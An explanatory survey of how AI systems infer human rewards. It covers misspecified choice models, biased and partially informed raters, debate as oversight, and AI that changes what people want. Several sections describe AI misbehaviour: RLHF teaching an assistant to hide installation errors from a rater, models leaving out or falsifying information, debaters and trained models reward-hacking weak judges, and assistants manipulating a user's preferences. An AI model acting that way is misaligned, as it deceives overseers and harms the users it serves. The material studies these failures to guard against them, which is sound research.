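Every choice model will be at least slightly wrong, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this. They measured the model's error by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

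The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible human who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and would be likely to produce exactly those observations. Yet the learner's estimate of that human's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

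Hong and colleagues' example amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner sees a single setting, right at 1, and infers that the person likes high settings. In fact the person likes low settings but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person's behaviour as a whole is almost exactly what the model predicts, but the learner's only observation fell inside it. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the bias has to be exactly where the data are.

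The encouraging theorem rules out such spikes. It guarantees that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

so halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared reward error. The condition is *strong log-concavity*. Take any action, plot the logarithm of its probability against a reward parameter, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least the amount c. This has to be true of both the real person and the assumed model. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has put someone off vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring them back to vanilla.

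For a choice between two options, noisy rationality meets the condition, but the guarantee can be weak. The curve bends by b² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A. With b = 1 and reward differences of at most 1, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If differences can be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300, because people facing a difference that large choose so consistently that their choices carry little information about its size.

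Even sensible behaviour can break the condition when decisions involve planning. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so as θ rises, someone who plans well stops moving up and later starts again. Because this can happen without any bias, Dragan's view that human behaviour almost satisfies the condition is best treated as an educated guess.

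The guarantee also doesn't protect the ranking from a large bias. The liking for flattery is smooth and meets the condition (as long as rewards are bounded), but it still ranks the worse answer first. The theorem does give a reason to keep improving the model. If the designer accounts for most of the flattery effect and leaves only 0.5 unexplained, the inferred difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and A ranks first again.

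Hong and colleagues then tested this prediction in experiments. In some, simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they went crossed small grids towards a goal. Others used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, with simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case, when the errors in the model of the person were small, the errors in the inferred reward were also small.

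The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate the group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from this behaviour. It started with a model of a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers blended more of the imitated human into that model, the learner's estimates of the pad's position improved, with no sudden large errors.

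This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to find, and every change brought its model closer to real behaviour. Designers who account for biases one at a time may not see the same steady improvement. If people like both flattery and long answers, the two biases can cancel out when they compare a flattering answer with a long one. Correcting for only one bias would then make the inferred reward worse.

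### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when the learned reward function leads to exactly the same best policy as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order. They studied perfect rationality, noisy rationality and *maximal causal entropy*, a related model in which people seek reward but also behave as randomly as they can.

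| Assumed model | The best policy is safe if the real person… | The whole ranking is safe if the real person… |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | never departs from the model | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Noisily rational | picks the best actions most often | is noisily rational, with any b |
| Maximal causal entropy | (no simple description) | fits the model, with any weight on randomness |

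Noisy rationality does well in this comparison because it tolerates errors in b and, if only the best policy matters, even in the shape of the noise. For example, the half-attentive person from earlier still picks the better of two answers most often, so the learner correctly identifies which is better, but it can go wrong when it adds up several faults. The person who likes flattery picks the worse answer most often, so the learner can be wrong even about which answer is better.

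None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because large rewards can cancel out at one discount factor and not at another. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is offered 900 points of reward now, with a loss of 1,000 points one step later and a chore now that they mildly dislike, worth −1. The later loss counts for 900, so the whole offer is worth −1 to them, and they usually turn it down, but not always.

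A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 counts the later loss as 910, so the gain and loss total −10. To explain why the person is only mildly reluctant, it has to value the chore at +9, and so it concludes that they like the chore. A smaller error in the discount factor can lead to the same wrong conclusion if the gain and loss are bigger, so no error is small enough to be safe in every case. Skalse and Abate found the same problem when the learner is wrong about how likely an action is to lead to each outcome.

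An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate counted a learned reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it couldn't distinguish a small error from a large one. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. This matters in practice because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely between studies. Many studies also suggest that people don't apply a constant discount factor and care disproportionately about immediate rewards.

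They proved something similar about tiny changes in behaviour. Someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it about 50.2% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. (A person who cares this little doesn't lose much from the mistake.)

The two groups measure error in the reward differently, so they seem to disagree about whether small errors are safe. If every reward in the chore example were a thousand times smaller, the learner would be wrong about the chore by only 0.01. By Hong and colleagues' measure, that error would be small, but the learner would still think that the person likes something they dislike. Skalse and Abate argue against measuring the absolute size of an error, because two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one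 reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

Skalse and Abate have the stronger argument if the learned reward is going to guide a powerful optimiser, because what matters then is which policy the reward ranks highest. Hong and colleagues' own limit on the effect of a wrong discount factor supports them. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.50 for 0.51 produces a model error of at most about 0.16, but for mistaking 0.98 for 0.99, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 200. The flattery bias has an error of about 0.27 and was enough to reverse a preference, so a limit of 200 is too high to rule out such reversals.

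However, Skalse and Abate's results are about the worst case. The chore example needs a gain and a loss that are huge compared with the chore and almost cancel out. A designer who knows that people don't have such wants may be able to rule these cases out, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could soften their results. But it is hard to make sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

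### Biases that help when the learner knows about them

Simulations give some idea of what a wrong choice model does outside the worst case. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, took the standard equation for ideal planning and changed one part at a time to represent a known bias, such as optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer.

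When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed noisy rationality, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further off. The learner assumes that the person saw both and concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

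In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This was true even when the learner confused a low discount factor with an inability to plan more than a few steps ahead, which are both forms of short-sightedness. So although a wrong discount factor is dangerous in principle, using one can still be clearly better than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

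More surprisingly, a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner knows the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner could barely improve on a random guess and gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally, so the typical probability of the true reward function rose to 50%.

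The noisy-rationality formula shows the same effect. A perfectly rational person always picks A, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so their choices reveal only which option they prefer. A noisy person with b = 1 picks A 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so their choices also reveal how much better A is. In the simulations on small random problems, every bias except the one based on loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, given enough data. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they hadn't tried this with real people, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely.

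### Options that the person never considered

All these models also assume that the learner knows which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. But the shopper noticed only one packet, so the purchase isn't evidence of which they would have preferred.

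This is less of a problem when people compare two answers on a screen, because the options are known. A robot that learns from demonstrations or everyday behaviour has to guess what else the person could have done. Sometimes the person does something the robot's model had ruled out, and the robot can then detect that the model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

Freedman and colleagues simulated the less obvious cases, using robots that learned from demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by having the wrong list of options:

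| What the robot got wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both lists contain the best route, but the robot's list is too short | 0.04 |
| Both lists contain the best route, but the robot's list is too long | −0.04 (a slight gain) |
| The person missed the best route, and the robot's list contains all of the person's options and more | 0.23 |
| The person missed the best route, and each list contains routes that the other lacks | 2.06 |

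The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved that these two kinds of error cancel out on average if they are equally likely. The worst losses, including one of 24.7, are in the last row. In these cases, the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person had to choose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the route the person had rejected, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

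Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the last case less likely. This is sensible for avoiding disasters, but it doesn't prevent the peanut mistake, which the robot made because it assumed too many options. To avoid that mistake, the robot needs a model of what the shopper noticed.

### Richer choice models since 2025

Noisy rationality is still the standard model in 2026, but some researchers have relaxed parts of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It assumes instead that they learn, so that over time they do about as well on average as if they had known the best policy from the start. This is not enough to recover all of their preferences, because someone can learn the best action without revealing how they rank the others. If the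 person is also noisily rational while learning, the error in the inferred reward has an upper limit that depends on how often they visit each situation. But the paper points out that a perfectly noisily rational learner would already have to know the value of every action, and real learners don't.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let b vary from one judgement to the next. They used questions that tend to trigger cognitive biases. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model reads each judgement and estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias.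 As this probability rises, b falls from close to 1, where the judgement counts almost fully, to close to 0, where it hardly counts.

To see why b has to vary, suppose three people give the biased answer to a question for every one who gives the correct answer. If b is the same for everyone, changing it rescales the inferred difference in reward but can't change its sign, so the biased answer always gets the higher inferred reward. If b varies between people, the correct answer gets the higher inferred reward when the people who chose it are assigned a b more than three times as high as the others.

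The experiments fit this analysis. Horter and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated judgements in which the biased answer won three times out of four, then tested it on 2,900 questions. With any fixed b, the model gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. With a varying b, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. When the simulated people were biased only half the time, the model gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time with a fixed b and 82.7% with a varying b.

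The gains depended almost entirely on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed b, scores rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four that it detected at close to chance. On the larger of the two datasets, Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types where its verdicts tended to be the opposite of the correct ones, and reversing its verdicts on those.

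Someone has to decide which answers these labels mark as mistakes, and that decision is the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's judgements only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda question, where one answer is wrong according to probability theory, but it is harder to apply to a rater who prefers the flattering answer, because no theorem determines whether that preference is a mistake.

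## Modelling what people notice, know and can check

A choice model describes how someone picks between options they can see and understand. A person supervising an AI often sees only part of what it did, or can't tell whether it worked, so they can reward bad behaviour even if they choose perfectly given what they know. All five bottlenecks that Voudouris and colleagues describe can arise in a single job, such as one where an AI agent is improving an online shop and a manager has to approve its work.

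- Biased and context-sensitive judgement. The manager prefers one page design to another, then changes their mind after seeing a third design that nobody would choose. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list such context effects among the distortions in human feedback, along with people's habit of stopping at the first option that seems good enough.
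- Plural and contested values. The agent adds a pop-up that raises sales. One manager is pleased, and another thinks the pop-up manipulates customers.
- Limited attention and throughput. The agent produces thousands of lines of logs in a few minutes, and the manager reads the last screen. (Vigilance can also fall over months of use.)
- Limited counterfactual reasoning. Sales rise after a change, but to judge the change the manager has to work out what sales would have been without it.
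- Expertise-limited verification. The manager reads the agent's code but can't tell whether it will run, which is an example that UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, gives of work that people can't judge unaided.

No single remedy will fix all of these problems. More time would help a manager who skipped the log, but not one who can't read code. Better information may not settle a disagreement between two managers about the pop-up, because neither is necessarily mistaken.

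### Rating what is visible

Limited attention and limited expertise affect training in a similar way, because in both cases the supervisor rewards what they think happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with the example of an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. A failed installation normally prints an error message, but the assistant can run the command with error messages suppressed. If nothing about the software appears in the log, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

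In the formal version, s is everything that happened and o is the part that the person sees. B(s′ | o) is the probability that the person gives to s′ being what really happened, given what they saw. They rate the outcome at its expected reward:

rating of s = the sum, over every possible s′, of B(s′ | o) × the true reward of s′

The person is otherwise assumed to be noisily rational, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns the rating as if that were the true reward.

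Suppose the person thinks that a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure. With some made-up rewards, the ratings are:

| What happened | True reward | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | 6 | 6 |
| It failed and the log shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | −6 | −0.6 |
| The assistant didn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

If installations succeed half the time, an assistant that shows its errors earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and its average rating is also 0.5. An assistant that hides its errors earns 0 on average, but its average rating is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, unless the person thinks a silent log has more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure.

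That much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the person thinks 90% of silent logs conceal a failure, so they rate a silent log at −5.4, and suppose installations succeed only 10% of the time. The best policy is not to try, which is worth 0 but leaves a silent log. An open attempt gets a higher average rating, −3.9, so the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail to avoid looking as if it hid something. In one of Lang and colleagues' simulations with a suspicious rater, standard RLHF produced the same mistake.

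Lang and colleagues call hiding the error *deceptive inflation*, because the AI improves its rating by making the person overestimate it more. They call the needless attempt *overjustification*, because the AI gives up true reward and the person underestimates it less. They proved that if RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one because the person sees too little, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is a simple identity:

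average rating = average true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher average rating than the best policy but a lower true reward, so it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work and calls the gap between average rating and average true reward the *evaluation error*.

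A designer could try to fix this by telling the learner what the person sees and believes, but the ratings may still not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates that log at 6. Success could be worth 6 in both cases, or it could be worth 12 with errors suppressed and 0 without. A learner that settles on the second explanation will suppress errors, even though its model of what the person sees and believes is correct.

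Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF chose badly. A learner that knew the person's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. When the ratings contain enough information, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the reward. But nobody knows a real rater's beliefs about everything happening on a computer, and raters differ. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, such as whether the software works.

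The paper's analysis also leaves out an AI that lies about its results, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. The paper cites two pieces of early evidence that real systems behave deceptively. In 2024 experiments by Wen and others, RLHF produced deceptive behaviour when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. OpenAI's system card for o1, a model from the same year, showed that the model sometimes left out important information or knowingly gave false information. When a model leaves out a problem, the effect on a rater is the same as that of a silent log.

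### Checking an adviser who is usually right

Letting supervisors investigate seems a natural remedy when they reward the wrong things because they see too little. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when people know the AI is usually right. They were concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence, and *confirmation bias*, the tendency of people to favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

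In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned a language model and then gave a final answer. The experimenters told them the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

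Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers scored 73% on average, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people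 are too few to show that people research better without an AI, but the AI's answers didn't clearly help.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. So did a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, since most of the answers were right. But someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, become less sure of the wrong answers as they learn more. Misleading websites might explain part of the increase. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any claim in the AI's explanation made participants more confident in its conclusion.

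Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. A supervisor who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time scores 75% but catches none of its errors. A supervisor who catches half of its errors and wrongly rejects a fifth of its correct answers scores 72.5%, but is a much better safeguard if errors are harmful.

Offering alternatives doesn't necessarily help either. Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers and looked at cases where the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right. In those cases, on a deception-detection task, raters who chose one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. The candidates appeared in random order with no sign of how the AI had ranked them, so the raters can't have been deferring to its ranking. The AI's wrong answer may simply have seemed plausible to them too.

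Earlier research had looked more promising. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things that the AI doesn't.

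### Debate and its model of the judge

Debate is meant to help a supervisor find an AI's errors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. If developers train the AIs to win, each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Whether this premise is true depends on the judge. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates about tax law but only 40% of debates about medicine. Training would then reward honesty about tax and dishonesty about medicine. A designer couldn't see this from accuracy averaged over all subjects, and so needs to know which kinds of question the judge gets wrong.

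For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements across five experimental conditions. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They recruited people so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the false one.

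In the main debate condition, the share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). As in Recchia and colleagues' second study, one-sided advice made people more confident whether or not the advice was right.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would score 50%, and people in the debate condition had more room to improve because they started ten points lower than those with the single adviser. The gain also comes from one condition rather than all 507 judgements. In another condition, people who read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic scored 58.4%. That is not significantly better than guessing, so it's unclear how far the benefit extends to related questions.

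After debate, more confident people were more often correct. In the pooled debate and group-discussion data, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When people's votes were combined, with more weight for confident voters, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

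These results don't show that debate is better than a good adviser. Recchia and colleagues' AI chose which answer to defend and was right 75% of the time, while Carro and colleagues' adviser had to defend whichever statement it was given. Anyone who always believed the assigned adviser would be right about half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than when a modern frontier model advised them freely, and Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide one.

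### Replacing human judges with models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many developers use language models to judge other models. (Using a model to play a user is a different matter.) Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models that were weaker than the debaters, with mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
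| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Most of the models were still more accurate than people after the debate, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. That knowledge is little help when the supervised AI knows something the judge doesn't. To test how models revise mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed them to start with either a true or a false view of the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with the false view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model might keep its assigned view to follow the instruction rather than because it believes it.

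In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges also did better than model judges under every method tested. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. The models of that time were much weaker than today's, so it is now more useful to ask what makes a model a good judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. The tasks were programming problems and abstract puzzles with answers that a program could check. One AI proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

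The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after seeing the critique. This drop in checking resembles automation bias in people. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test before using a model as a judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

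Their experiments measured how well judges did when no one had been trained to exploit them. Such training makes judging harder, because convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem, as the post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) points out. The paper trained models on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Training a single model to please the judge led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task well. Debate reduced this, but only with limits of up to 150 words on what the debaters wrote. Without such limits, the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge. The limits may also leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

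For now, a developer can't assume that a method tested on people will work with a model as judge, or that one model can replace another. Developers also have a reason to keep some human judges even where models are more accurate on average. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two different models. If someone could always tell which source was right, combining people with a model would give 78% to 79% accuracy, against 75% for the two models together. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

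### Which errors oversight can survive

Several methods are meant to produce good decisions from fallible judges, but each depends on an assumption about how the judges fail. The simplest is a majority vote. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong 21.6% of the time and a panel of seven 12.6%. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is still wrong 30% of the time. On a question that each judge independently gets wrong 60% of the time, a panel of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, so voting makes the decision worse.

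Language models on the same panel often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from enlarging a panel from three models to seven. When all seven were copies of one model, discussion slightly lowered their accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In these panels, correct judges in the minority switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect ones switched to the right answer. In panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary, and can't say whether the mix of models or the mix of personas led to the improvement.

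Carro and colleagues were testing an idea from Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Their 2026 theoretical paper on judge hacking shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. This would work only if the jurors' errors differ on the questions that a dishonest debater can steer towards, which is a stronger requirement than differing on average. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that requirement, because its debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't look for the jury's weak points.

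Another approach is to design the debate to withstand judges' systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but assumes nothing about which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

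The assumption that people are rarely wrong can fail if debaters change which questions people face. Suppose people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, namely those about one obscure chemical. If debaters learn to steer every argument towards that chemical, people will be wrong every time, even though the 1% figure is correct. Irving points out that developers can see which questions trained debaters raise. They would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions.

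In the comments on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers, or that developers could raise ε until the method stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second approach sets the error allowance by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

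In *prover–estimator debate*, one AI breaks a complicated claim into simpler ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The guarantee that an honest AI can win requires a stable breakdown. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that the known way of building one assumes each simpler claim has several independent pieces of evidence, and that consulting the human judge can't confirm their independence. The post's author doesn't work on debate and no specialist had checked the analysis, but the method's inventors also list the problem as open.

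*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same objection to using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research. For example, ten studies might all conclude that an AI is honest because they used the same flawed test. A judge who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even after reading every study correctly.

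## Modelling people whose wants the AI can change

If an AI's behaviour changes what a person wants, it's unclear which of their wants the AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about vegetables. Alice then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

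### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, keeps states s and actions a, and adds a set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in. The transition rule becomes P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the AI's action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′).

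The cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how they rate the AI's behaviour, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or a corrected belief as a change in what someone wants, but they define the cognitive state broadly because existing reward-learning methods can't separate beliefs and moods from preferences.

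In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. Each version of Bob has a view about both actions:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's rating | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's rating | +100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he came to believe them, while converted Bob always wants to see them, so no policy is best by both sets of ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this *normative ambiguity*.

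Suppose the designer scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, much as a recommender system does when it counts clicks. Ordinary Bob rates the first push at −100, but converted Bob rates every later push at +100. Over three steps, pushing scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 3 × 10 = 30, so the AI does best by converting him. Over two steps, pushing scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the AI does better by leaving him alone.

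An ordinary Markov decision process could also represent this by treating Bob's state of mind as part of the world. But whoever writes the reward function must still decide which version of Bob rates each step. If the current Bob always rates the current step, the result is the one just calculated.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the two versions of Bob could outbid each other forever. If Bob rated the first push far below −100 because he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, as a defender of that result might expect, converted Bob could raise his own ratings to get his way. Adding up the ratings also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale.

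In another of their examples, which is harder to defend, an AI can put someone into a state in which they rate everything 20 points higher. The person normally rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, so in the altered state they rate them 25 and 20. Leaving them alone for three steps scores 15. Influencing them twice and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, although they prefer being left alone in both states. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a preference held in every state. That seems right if the ratings express a judgement about what the AI should do, but less clear if they measure how good the person's life feels.

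### Scoring by what the person wanted at the start

The designer can score everything by Bob's initial wants, so that the AI gains nothing by giving him new ones. This works if the designer measures those wants while Bob is his ordinary self. In that case, over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and pushing him scores −300.

If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measured his wants, pushing conspiracy theories on him scores 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. If he later returns to his ordinary self by chance, the AI scores best by converting him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring Bob's wants again every few months may not help, since converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also give a more everyday example, a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing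 unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that scores itself by his initial wants will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

Judging by a person's initial wants can also give the AI a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that judges its actions by this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the old Derek would have approved.

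### Eight ways to decide whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They count a policy as influencing someone if the person's wants develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person, even if only as a side effect. The table shows what is best for the AI to do by each objective over three steps, when Bob starts as his ordinary self and Derek has not yet become a poet.

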